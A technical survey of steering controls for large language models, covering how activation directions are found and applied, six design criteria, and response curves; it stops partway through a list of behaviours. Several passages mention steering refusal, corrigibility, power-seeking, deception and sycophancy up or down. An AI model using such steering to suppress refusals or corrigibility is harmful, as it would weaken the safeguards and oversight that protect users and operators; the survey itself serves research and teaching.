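# Design criteria for steering controls in large language models

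## What a steering control is and what is asked of it

A steering control is an adjustable setting that shifts one chosen property of a large language model's behavior without retraining. For example, a writer can drag a formality slider to the right to make the next draft more formal. Researchers have built controls for warmth, for agreeing with the user's opinions and for refusing requests, and a programmer with the right software can now set one up in a few lines of code. Making one that people can use is harder. The formality slider may also make the text longer, have no effect on some prompts, or produce incoherent text at its far end.

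### From a prompt to a text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33, with smaller amounts for other words. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw gave "all", then "the" now stands at 0.77. All the prose a chatbot produces comes out of this loop. A prompt is the text that the loop starts from, and a response is its continuation; answers follow questions because they did so in the training text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

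The model is a collection of numbers called parameters, or loosely weights. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters, and training on more than 15 trillion tokens fixed their values. These values stay the same whatever the user types, but the activations change with the prompt. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token to make a prediction.

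The model computes these lists in stages called layers. A layer takes the current list for a token, works out two corrections and adds both to the list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the step in one line:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the list for one token after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term uses only that token's own list. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

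Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The idea comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) builds on it with the proposition that the stream is the only channel between layers. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A 100-token prompt therefore produces about 13 million numbers.

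In addition to the corrections from the model's own layers, a programmer can add a list of numbers to the stream halfway through the model, and every later layer will compute from the altered total. Most of the controls that researchers study work this way.

### A setting that changes a distribution

Because a language model draws tokens at random, the same prompt gives different texts on different runs, and a single before-and-after pair is poor evidence of what a control does. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) handles this by fixing a set of prompts, sampling outputs and scoring each output on one or more properties. The distribution of scores is the model's profile, and steering is anything that changes the profile. The paper defines steering this way for prompts, but the definition also applies to any other kind of steering.

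A steering control is then a map from a setting $s$ to a distribution of outputs, $p_s(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the text. Setting zero normally leaves the model as it was. If $g_i$ is a function that scores a text on property $i$, the effect of the control on that property is a difference of averages:

$$E_i(s) = \text{average of } g_i(y) \text{ at setting } s \;-\; \text{average of } g_i(y) \text{ at setting } 0$$

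Both averages are taken over the same prompts. The subtraction matters because a prompt can produce the target trait on its own. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) points out that a request to summarise an academic paper brings out a formal, academic tone without any steering, so a judge who looked only at the steered text would wrongly credit the control with that formality.

A control's target property is the property it is meant to change, and the choice of $g_i$ determines what the slider's label means in practice. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) scores texts by fixed rules: word count for length, Flesch-Kincaid grade for reading difficulty, and a measure based on part-of-speech frequencies for formality. It also rescales each score so that the middle 95% of values in its source texts runs from 0 to 1, which makes changes in length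 and formality roughly comparable. Anyone can check fixed rules, but part-of-speech frequencies capture only part of what readers perceive as formal, though Chang and colleagues did confirm that a language model acting as judge could detect changes in each property they chose.

The definition does not specify how the setting works. A slider that adds a hidden "write formally" instruction to the prompt counts as a steering control, and so does one that alters activations. The two can therefore be compared using the same scores.

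### Where a control can act

A control can act on the prompt, the activations or the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these options. Changing the prompt takes almost no resources and needs no access to the model's internals, but results vary with the phrasing and the order of any examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples. It usually does well on the task it was meant for, but it requires data and computing and is hard to undo. Changing activations while the model runs leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the intervention stops. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM, adds another place to intervene, the step that picks tokens after the model has computed their probabilities.

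A steering control can change a model's weights without retraining each time the setting changes, because someone trains a change to the weights once, in advance, and the setting then scales that change up or down. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes weight changes and activation changes in a single form with such a scaling number in front. In that form, adding a fixed list of numbers to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant that the layer already adds to its result. The distinction between activations and weights is therefore less sharp than the names suggest, and the two kinds of change differ mostly in size. For a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers and gives out 4,096, a fixed addition is 4,096 numbers, and a full change to the weights is nearly 16.8 million.

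Most users cannot choose which kind of control they use. As Miehling, Desmond and colleagues note, people often have no access to a model's weights or internals. Someone who uses a closed model through a website or a programming interface can change only the prompt and whatever settings the vendor offers. A common one is "temperature", which adjusts how random the model's word choices are. The vendor could put any kind of control behind a slider, and the user would have no direct way to tell which.

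Experiments on activations require a model whose weights are public, and researchers tend to pick small ones. Xu and colleagues used models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, while the large Llama model has 405 billion. Their results are good evidence of how controls can fail, but weaker evidence of how often a control would fail on the largest commercial models.

### Six criteria

A person who has to work with a steering control can reasonably ask six things of it.

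- The response should be monotonic: raising the setting never reverses the effect on the target property. The effect may level off, but it may not turn back.
- Quality should survive. Over the range of settings on offer, the text stays fluent, answers the prompt and keeps to the format the user requested.
- The control should be disentangled, meaning that it changes its target property and leaves the others as they were. Any other change is a side effect.
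- There should be few dimensions: a handful of controls, with no two of them doing the same job.
- The label should be true. The word beside the slider names the property that moves, and the names of the two poles, such as "formal" and "informal", fit what happens at each end.
- Behaviour should be consistent, so that a setting a user has learned on one prompt does about the same on the next.

Each paper states only some of these criteria, depending on its purpose. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how many directions in activation space it takes to control refusal. They require that the directions capture enough of the target behaviour to strengthen or suppress it reliably, and that they be minimally entangled with other behaviours and with the model's general abilities. Their scoring also accounts for quality by counting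 an incoherent response as a failure even when it shows the target behaviour. They do not need a criterion about labels because they chose refusal as the target in advance.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing interface that finds ways in which a model's drafts vary and offers them as sliders. Its design goals are for writers to recognise a useful change without having to think it up, adjust it by degrees, compare versions, and recover when a control turns out to be a poor one. The last goal matters because Mallavarapu and Gu expect some of their sliders to be mislabelled, entangled or redundant, which is why they call a slider an "interface hypothesis". DimSteer offers a reset button for such cases, whereas Wang and colleagues want a direction that is clean to begin with.

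Ostermann and colleagues propose a longer list of eight criteria for every method of adapting a model, but it has gaps too. Their "reliability" is close to consistency and their "specificity" to disentanglement, and they also consider how much computation a method needs and whether several changes combine without harm. They leave out a monotonic response and a true label. That makes sense because their comparison includes fine-tuning, which normally has neither a slider nor a label. Xu and colleagues use two quantities, the pull toward the target concept and the ability to produce a valid answer. A restaurant review that turns into "food food wonderful???" scores high on the first and low on the second, so a score for positive words alone would be a bad test of a positivity control.

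### Reading the criteria off a table

A numerical example makes the criteria easier to tell apart. It uses two controls and two properties, with each property measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Control raised by one unit | Change in formality | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Formality control | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Length control | +0.02 | +0.40 |

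Comparing the effects within a row shows how disentangled a control is. The length control is nearly disentangled, since its effect on formality is a twentieth of its effect on length. The formality control also raises length, by two thirds as much as it raises formality. A writer who wanted to change only formality could raise the formality control by one unit and lower the length control by half a unit, which gives +0.29 in formality and no change in length. That works only if the two effects add up, and the writer has to make a correction that a better formality control would make unnecessary.

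A test that draws its requests from ordinary chats could miss that a control for formality also makes text longer. Chang and colleagues observe that people often ask for text that is "more formal and longer" and rarely for text that is more formal but shorter, so the extra length would mostly look like what the user asked for.

For a control's label to be accurate, the row's name should match the column with the largest entry in that row. Both rows pass, although "formal and longer" would be a more accurate name for the formality control. The check covers only the properties that have columns, so a table without a column for warmth wouldn't show whether the formality control also made the text colder.

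The number of dimensions equals the number of rows, provided no row is roughly a multiple of another. If a designer added a "professional tone" control with entries of +0.29 and +0.19, the panel would have three sliders but still only two things to adjust. The table also needs a column for quality, measured as fluency or as whether the text does what the prompt requested, and the entries in that column should stay near or above zero.

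To check monotonicity, the evaluator has to repeat the measurement from one unit to two, from two to three, and so on, because a single table covers only one step. If the formality entries for three successive steps are +0.30, +0.10 and 0.00, the control has stopped having an effect, which is acceptable. If the third entry is −0.15 instead, the control has reversed, and a user who kept increasing it to get more formality would get less.

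The size of a unit is arbitrary, so the 0.40 for the length control in the table does not make it stronger than the formality control, at 0.30. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* shows how much units can vary between models. For one steering method, the coefficients (the numbers that set how strongly to steer) that worked on a small Llama model were more than twenty times smaller than those for the two other models in the study. Ratios within a row are safer to compare, at least while the effects grow in proportion to the setting.

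Measuring consistency requires a separate table for each prompt. An average change of +0.30 in formality could mean +0.30 on every prompt, +0.60 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, or +0.90 on half and −0.30 on the other half. In the last case, the slider makes half the texts less formal.

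## How a steering direction is found and applied

Most controls on activations are built in the same way. A researcher collects texts that have the target property and texts that lack it, runs the model on both, and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then uses these records to compute a steering direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations at that layer. While the model writes, software adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, and the slider sets the multiple. Each stage involves choices, some of which affect how well the control meets the six criteria.

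### Contrasting examples

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) starts from a single pair of prompts, one for the property, such as love, and one for its opposite, such as hate. The direction is the difference between their activations, so it also includes the effects of other differences between the prompts, such as length and wording. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead used hundreds of pairs whose members were almost identical. Each pair repeats a two-option question, answered "A" in one version and "B" in the other. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the answer that accepts the change counts as positive for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. The two versions differ only in the final letter, but Panickssery and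 colleagues could always tell the "A" activations from the "B" ones. The effect of the letter averages out only if the positive answer is "A" about as often as it is "B".

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, uses looser contrasts. The positive set contains 72 responses in which GPT-4o-mini was told to work in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The negative set contains 72 ordinary responses to other instructions, written by Gemma, the model to be steered. This method costs less than a hundredth of a cent per example and works for any concept that someone can describe. However, because different models wrote the two sets, a direction computed from them may contain some of the difference between GPT-4o-mini's prose and Gemma's.

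Many methods need a single activation vector per example, not one per token. Panickssery and colleagues use the vector at the answer letter. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) uses the one at the final token because it can reflect all the preceding text. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) averages over all tokens of the response, which seems sensible for style, since no single token makes a text formal.

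### Difference of means

The simplest direction is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

As an invented illustration, suppose that activations have two numbers instead of thousands and that there are three pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (5, 4) | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
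| Negative | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) |

The direction is (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0). It raises the first number and leaves the second alone.

This method needs labelled examples and one run of the model on each, but no training. Panickssery and colleagues used it to compute a direction in under five minutes on one graphics processor. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls this method the most established way to build a steering vector.

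Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason for its success. They ask for the one vector $v$ that, added to each negative activation, lands closest to its positive partner, measured by average squared distance. Write $d$ for the difference within a pair and $m$ for the average of these differences. Then

$$\text{average of } \lVert d - v \rVert^2 \;=\; \text{average of } \lVert d - m \rVert^2 \;+\; \lVert m - v \rVert^2$$

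The first term on the right does not depend on $v$, and the second is zero only when $v = m$. The difference of means is therefore optimal for positioning activations, but the proof doesn't show that the model then writes better or behaves more as intended. Im and Li therefore also tested the method on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using separate questions to choose the best multiplier for each method. Difference of means gave the target answer the highest average probability on all seven. For refusal, that probability was 88%, compared with 79% for a classifier direction and 64% for a principal component of the differences.

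The difference-of-means method is designed to produce a strong average effect on the target property. It separates that property from others only as well as the examples do, so if the formal examples are also longer, the direction also encodes length. The method also ignores how much individual examples vary. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) addresses this problem in a network that generates pairs of particles, where the aim is to shift one class of pairs and leave the rest in place. With a difference of means, individual pairs can move a long way while their shifts cancel out in the average. A second formula, the Fisher criterion, keeps the spread of the other class small but lets that class drift as a whole, so the paper adds a third that penalises both spread and drift. A language model steered by averages has the same weakness, which would show up on a slider as side effects and inconsistency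 between prompts.

### Weights of a classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the sums separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and the list of weights can then serve as a steering direction. This method needs the same labelled examples as a difference of means, plus a short training run.

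The weights that best separate positive from negative examples can make a poor steering direction. In the table above, the first number alone separates the two groups badly, since the positives have 5, 3 and 1 and the negatives have 3, 1 and −1. The first number minus the second separates them perfectly, giving 1 for every positive and −1 for every negative. Training therefore moves the weights toward (1, −1). Adding those weights lowers the second number, even though its average is the same in both groups.

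Im and Li show that training from zero weights first moves in the direction of the mean difference and may then drift away from it, especially with few examples. Even when the direction is good, its length is arbitrary. A common fix is to rescale the weights by the standard deviation of the activations along them, but this doesn't guarantee the right length. The method is good at detecting whether a property is present, and a designer could use it for that. In AxBench, however, classifier directions detected concepts about as well as differences of means did but steered less than half as well.

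### Principal components

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the axis along which a set of points is most spread out, then the axis at right angles to the first along which they are next most spread out, and so on. It does not use information about which points are positive. On the six activations in the table, the first axis is roughly (0.77, 0.64), and moving along it raises both numbers. PCA finds this axis first because the examples vary more along that diagonal than between the two groups.

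This result depends heavily on how the data are prepared. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions of PCA. One first subtracts the midpoint of each pair, which turns the six points into copies of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and so recovers the right axis. The other applies PCA to the differences within pairs. Here all three differences are (2, 0), and, as Im and Li point out, identical differences have no variance, so the first component is undefined. The sign is arbitrary in both versions, so EasySteer sets it by checking which end of the axis the positive examples fall on. In real activations for corrigibility, Im and Li found that the positive and negative examples differed along a line nearly perpendicular to the axis PCA found.

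That makes PCA a weak way to reach a target chosen in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu use it without a target. They sample 30 responses to one prompt, average each response's activations at the second-to-last layer, and take the first two components as candidate controls. The method needs no contrasting examples or labels, although a language model has to name the axes afterwards. They asked eight people which sliders they would like for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 73% of the discovered axes matched something people had requested, and the axes covered 44% of the requests. Coverage could not have exceeded 52%, because people made about four requests per prompt and the method offered two axes. An axis matched a request if their labels scored at least 0.65 on an automatic similarity measure, and the share of matching axes falls as that threshold rises.

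PCA on activations is appealing partly because activations contain more than the surface of the text. PCA on a numerical summary of the same 30 texts, made by a separate program, mostly found differences in length and shared vocabulary, and only 38% of its axes matched a request. The advantage of activations does not hold for every model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat's activations, 35% of the axes matched, because structure varied more than style in the leading components.

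This use of PCA favours few dimensions by design, because it ranks the axes by how much variation they explain and keeps them at right angles. Axes at right angles in activation space can still have overlapping effects on the text. For example, in DimSteer, which Mallavarapu and Gu built on this method, a prompt about a night market produced separate sliders for "Vivid" and "Sensational".

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

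A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has two lists of numbers. The encoder list is used to measure how strongly the feature is present in an activation, and the decoder list is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. To steer, software adds a multiple of the decoder list to the model's activations. A variant called clamping holds the feature's strength at a fixed value instead.

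Training a sparse autoencoder takes a large collection of activations but no examples of any particular property. The trained network supplies thousands of directions at once, usually with automatically generated labels that give the designer a name for each slider from the start. The method favours disentanglement because rebuilding each activation from only a few directions pushes each one toward representing a single thing.

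Someone still has to find the right feature. Wu and colleagues note that the available labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, which would make it harder to find a feature for a control such as warmth. They also used their labelled examples to choose the features that best separated positive from negative texts, but these steered slightly worse than the original ones.

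### Directions trained on the output

All the methods so far compute a direction from recorded activations, which does not guarantee that the direction will affect the text as intended. A supervised steering vector is instead trained on a set of desired responses. It starts as an arbitrary list of numbers. The training program adds it to the activations, measures the probability the model then assigns to those responses, and adjusts the numbers to raise that probability. The model's own weights stay fixed.

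Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one direction $w$ both to detect a concept and to produce it. Each token's score is $h \cdot w$, where $h$ is the token's activation, or zero if that product is negative. The method averages the $k$ highest scores in the text, multiplies $w$ by that average, and adds the result to every activation. Training raises the probability of the desired responses under this change and penalises the scores of tokens outside the top $k$. After training, a user can set the strength by hand, as with any other direction.

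Training a steering direction on the model's output requires example responses and a training run that passes error signals back through the model, which takes more memory and time than recording activations. It favours both effect and quality, because the training examples are fluent answers to instructions that also contain the concept. AxBench ranked ReFT-r1 first among the activation methods for steering, but it ranked a plain supervised steering vector last, so training on the output does not by itself guarantee good steering. Neither method's training includes a term for preserving unrelated properties, and ReFT-r1 could learn the style of GPT-4o-mini along with the concept.

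### Scaling and adding

With a direction $v$ and a coefficient $\alpha$, the plain formula is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive coefficient pushes toward one pole and a negative one toward the other. Many designers first divide $v$ by its length to get a unit direction $\hat{v}$, so that $\alpha$ alone sets the distance. Norm-scaled steering goes a step further and makes the push proportional to the length of the activation it is changing:

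$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

In the example, $v$ is (2, 0) and $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0). An activation of (4, 3) has length 5, since 16 + 9 = 25. With $\alpha = 0.2$, norm-scaled steering adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the first number and gives (5, 3). Plain steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ also gives (5, 3). For an activation twice as long, (8, 6), plain steering still adds 1 and gives (9, 6), while norm-scaled steering adds 2 and gives (10, 6).

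The second formula should help with consistency, because a given coefficient produces the same relative change wherever it is applied. However, coefficients from the two formulas cannot be compared. *Sampling Reveals Style* uses the plain formula with a coefficient of 0.6 on a unit direction, which moves the activation a distance of 0.6. DimSteer uses the norm-scaled formula with sliders from −1.5 to 1.5, so at either end of a slider the addition is 1.5 times as long as the activation. At the positive end, it would take (4, 3) to (11.5, 3).

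Wu and colleagues multiply the slider's number by the largest score the direction reached on their test texts, so a setting of 1 corresponds to the concept's strongest natural presence in those texts. This makes settings easier to compare between concepts, but a single extreme text can change the scale.

### Which layer and which tokens

Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by testing all of them. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Positive and negative examples began to form separate groups about a third of the way through the model. These results fit the usual explanation that the earliest layers have not yet computed the property and that a change near the end leaves few layers to act on it.

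Mallavarapu and Gu compared six layers of Qwen3.5-4B for DimSteer, using a language model to judge pairs of texts steered in opposite directions. No layer was best for every prompt and axis. They chose layer 21, from the range (18 to 24) that most often gave visible changes in fluent, relevant text. The judging covered contrast, fluency and fit to the task together, whereas choosing a layer only for the largest effect could reduce the quality of the text.

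Another test takes less compute because it uses only the recorded activations and doesn't require the model to generate anything. Torop and colleagues classify each example by whether it is nearer the positive or the negative mean, and prefer the places where this is most accurate. In the six-point example, this method would classify four of the six points correctly. The test relies on the assumption that good separation means good steering, which the classifier results above give reason to doubt.

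The direction must also be added at particular tokens. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt. Torop and colleagues include the prompt's own tokens, and DimSteer changes the activation of each token as the model generates it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) treats where a direction is extracted and where it is added as separate choices, though its main tests use the position just before the answer for both. Because adding any large enough vector may change an answer, the tests also add random vectors of the same length to check whether the effect depends on the steering direction itself.

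### Steering inside attention

Most researchers add the direction to the residual stream, but Torop and colleagues add it inside the attention step, where several attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. The head's output is an average of the values, weighted by how well each earlier token's key matches the current token's query.

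An addition has a different effect on each list:

- Adding $\alpha_v v$ to every value adds exactly $\alpha_v v$ to the head's output, because the weights sum to 1.
- Adding $\alpha_q q$ to the queries changes the weights. The ratio between the weights of tokens $i$ and $j$ grows by a factor of $\exp(\alpha_q\, q \cdot (K_i - K_j)/\sqrt{d'})$, where $K_i$ and $K_j$ are their keys and $d'$ is the length of the lists. If the product divided by $\sqrt{d'}$ is 1, a coefficient of 0.7 about doubles the ratio.
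- Adding the same list to every key does nothing. It changes all the matching scores for a query by the same amount, and the weights depend only on differences between scores.

Torop and colleagues chose this site based on how well the nearest-mean test separated examples of four behaviours, such as power-seeking and truthfulness, in every attention head of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In all eight combinations of model and behaviour, the share of query and value spaces that separated the examples well was larger than the share of head outputs, which earlier work had steered. Good separation does not guarantee that steering will work, however, because they also found that the keys separate concepts better than the head outputs, yet steering the keys has no effect.

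The stronger evidence comes from steered responses. Some version of DISCO scored best in 13 of 16 experiments, which covered increasing and decreasing behaviours in the two models. The largest gain was in promoting corrigibility in Gemma, where DISCO averaged 3.61 and the runner-up 3.03 on a judge's scale of 1 to 4. For the three behaviours scored this way, the researchers allowed only coefficients that spoiled at most 3% of responses on a separate set of prompts.

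Steering the input to attention applies the same coefficient to the queries and the values of every head. DISCO, short for "disentangled communication", sets the two coefficients separately, which is a different sense of "disentangled" from the one in the six criteria. This helps because the coefficient for queries could be three to eight times larger than the one for values before the text broke down. The experiments measured the target behaviour and the quality of the text, but not whether formality or length also changed. Two coefficients would also mean two controls for one property, but a single slider could scale both in a fixed ratio, as Torop and colleagues did in most of their tests to avoid searching every combination.

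### Steering the vocabulary

After the last layer, the model scores each word as the product $c \cdot e$, where $c$ is the last activation and $e$ is the word's output embedding, a list of numbers for that word. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LM-Steer, a control that acts at this point by replacing each embedding $e$ with $e + \epsilon W e$, where $W$ is a learned table of numbers and $\epsilon$ is the control's setting.

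They wanted a control that users could adjust continuously and combine with others, and the formula supports both. For two words with embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

$$c \cdot (e_1 - e_2) + \epsilon\, c \cdot W(e_1 - e_2)$$

This is linear in $\epsilon$, so if the preceding text is fixed, raising $\epsilon$ always moves the odds between two words in the same direction. This guarantee covers only one word at a time. Once a different word has been chosen, the model computes a new $c$ for the rest of the text, and the formula doesn't ensure that a score for the whole text rises steadily. To combine two controls, the software adds their tables, $\epsilon_1 W_1 + \epsilon_2 W_2$. The controls also interact, and Han and colleagues observed that more negative sentiment could bring more toxic comments.

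Training makes texts with the property more probable at a small positive $\epsilon$. If there are examples of the opposite, it also makes those more probable at $-\epsilon$. For one version of GPT-2, $W$ has 1.6 million parameters, 0.2% of the model's total. Thirty training examples were enough to reduce toxicity noticeably, though fluency improved with more.

The simpler option of adding a fixed list of numbers to $c$ would give each word the same bonus or penalty in every context, like a soft blacklist. LM-Steer beat that approach in tests on toxic language. But LM-Steer still works by changing word choice, and Han and colleagues say it doesn't suit properties such as sentence structure or persuasion through argument.

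### Building the concepts into the model

The methods above look for directions in models that weren't designed for steering. Guide Labs, a language model company, trained Steerling-8B with named concepts as part of its structure. Every prediction passes through a module that holds a strength for each concept, and the score of each possible word is a linear function of those strengths. A user can therefore raise the strength of a concept such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations", or set it to zero to remove the concept's contribution.

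Steerling-8B generates text by starting with masked positions and filling them in over several rounds. The control acts only on positions that are still undecided, so its effect weakens as more of the text is filled in. The model's design should help keep labels accurate, because the names exist before anyone builds a slider, and should make controls easier to combine, because their contributions add up. As in LM-Steer, linear scores let the control change the odds of individual words, but this doesn't ensure that the whole text has the intended property.

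The published results are the company's own. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, scored by a language model. Steering raised the average score for the presence of the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371, which is 84% of the starting level. Nguyen concludes that steering adds the concept without seriously reducing quality. But he averages the two scores together as if they shared a scale, and on that scale the concept score is still only a little over half the quality score. The test compares steering with the unsteered model, not with another steering method. Steerling-8B is also a base model, which continues text and hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so the test can't show whether the controls would work in a chatbot.

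## Whether a stronger setting gives a stronger effect

However a designer finds a steering direction, the user gets a number to adjust and expects a higher number to produce more of the property. This expectation combines four requirements, and a control can meet some but not others.

- The sign should be right: a positive setting gives more of the target property than the unsteered model shows, and a negative setting gives less.
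- There should be no reversals, which is the criterion of monotonicity.
- Equal steps should give equal changes, so that going from 1 to 2 adds as much formality as going from 0 to 1.
- The scale should mean the same thing for different controls, so that halfway along the formality slider is as large a change as halfway along the warmth slider.

Even when a control's effect never reverses as the setting increases, nearly all of the change can happen between two neighbouring settings. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering changes which piece of outside software a model chooses to use. In eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, the steering reached high accuracy between strengths of 0.5 and 1 and stayed there at every higher strength tested. This works well for turning an effect on or off, but it doesn't let a user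 make the effect slightly stronger or weaker.

### Response curves and their slopes

The basic tool for checking these demands is the response curve, a plot of the measured target property against the coefficient. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, draw such curves for 40 sets of two-option questions, with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. Their measure of the property is the model's raw score for the letter of the positive answer minus its raw score for the other letter. They average this difference over the questions at each coefficient and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of the line is the steerability score:

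$$s = \frac{\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar{\lambda})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar{\lambda})^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is a coefficient, $m_i$ is the average score at that coefficient, and the bars mark averages over all the coefficients. A large positive slope means steering has a strong effect in the intended direction, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect. Some individual prompts have a negative slope even when the average slope is positive.

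Tan and colleagues expect a good curve to be monotonic as well as steep, but the slope doesn't show whether it is monotonic. Suppose a control's average scores are 2, 4, 7 and 5 at settings −1, 0, 1 and 2. The average setting is 0.5 and the average score is 4.5, so the top of the fraction is 3.75 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 6 and the bottom is 5. The slope is positive, at 1.2, even though raising the setting from 1 to 2 lowers the score by two points. Scores of 2.7, 3.9, 5.1 and 6.3, which form a straight line, have the same slope. The slope also depends on the highest setting tested. Without the setting of 2, the first control would have a slope of 2.5.

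It helps to measure how closely the points follow the line. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) multiplies the size of the slope by the range of the scores and divides by the average distance from the line. The reversing control gets 1.2 × 5 / 1 = 6. A control with scores of 2.6, 4.0, 5.0 and 6.4 gets about 59, because its points are on average only 0.08 from their line. Plateaus and early saturation lower the result, but the sign of the slope doesn't affect it, so a control that consistently worked backwards would do just as well. The paper applies the measure to activations, not text, so a high value doesn't show that a reader would notice the change.

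The direct test for reversals is to check how the effect changes from each setting to the next. Here the changes are +2, +3 and −2. An evaluator needs enough samples at each setting to tell a real drop from noise.

Whether equal steps in a control's setting produce equal changes depends on the measure as well as the control. Suppose five equally spaced settings give raw score differences of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 on one question, a perfectly linear response. The corresponding probabilities of the positive answer are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. They follow an S-shaped curve, with the two middle steps almost four times as large as the outer two. Converting to probabilities can't create or remove a reversal on a single question, because a higher score difference always means a higher probability. Tan and colleagues chose raw scores partly because they expected them to be closer to linear, but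 a user who sees only the chosen answers would experience the S-shaped response.

### Why the curve bends

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the S shape from a simplified model of language in which a concept is a set of words. In this model, steering with a difference of means and coefficient $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each word $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $M(z)$ is the word's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones, so it is high for words that go with the concept.

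In an invented example, a letter can open with "hey" ($M = -1$), "hello" ($M = 1$) or "greetings" ($M = 2$). The last two count as formal.

| Coefficient | "hey" | "hello" | "greetings" | Formal words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

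Although "hello" is a formal word, its probability rises and then falls because the probability of "greetings" grows faster. A word's probability grows only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average rises with the coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words follow this pattern, while the words with the highest $M$ keep rising. The total probability of the formal words never falls, but it levels off, as the four steps in the table add 0.33, 0.48, 0.11 and 0.01.

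Results from real models mostly matched the theory. The researchers steered eleven models toward concepts such as joy, depression and evil, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and had a language model judge whether the concept was present. Plotted against steering strength, the concept's presence mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred when a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. This can't happen in the theory because it assumes every word belongs to a concept.

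The peak for a single word also comes at a different coefficient in each context. If the steep part of the S-curve similarly shifts between prompts, an average over many prompts will look straighter than the curve for any one of them. A slider could then pass a test of equal steps on average and still change the output abruptly on each prompt.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

The theory predicts that the target concept levels off, but scores for whole responses can turn back. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours of five types in Llama 3.1 8B:

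- persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate
- personality traits, such as extraversion
- misalignment behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy
- cues of style and format, such as capital letters
- public figures, such as Marie Curie

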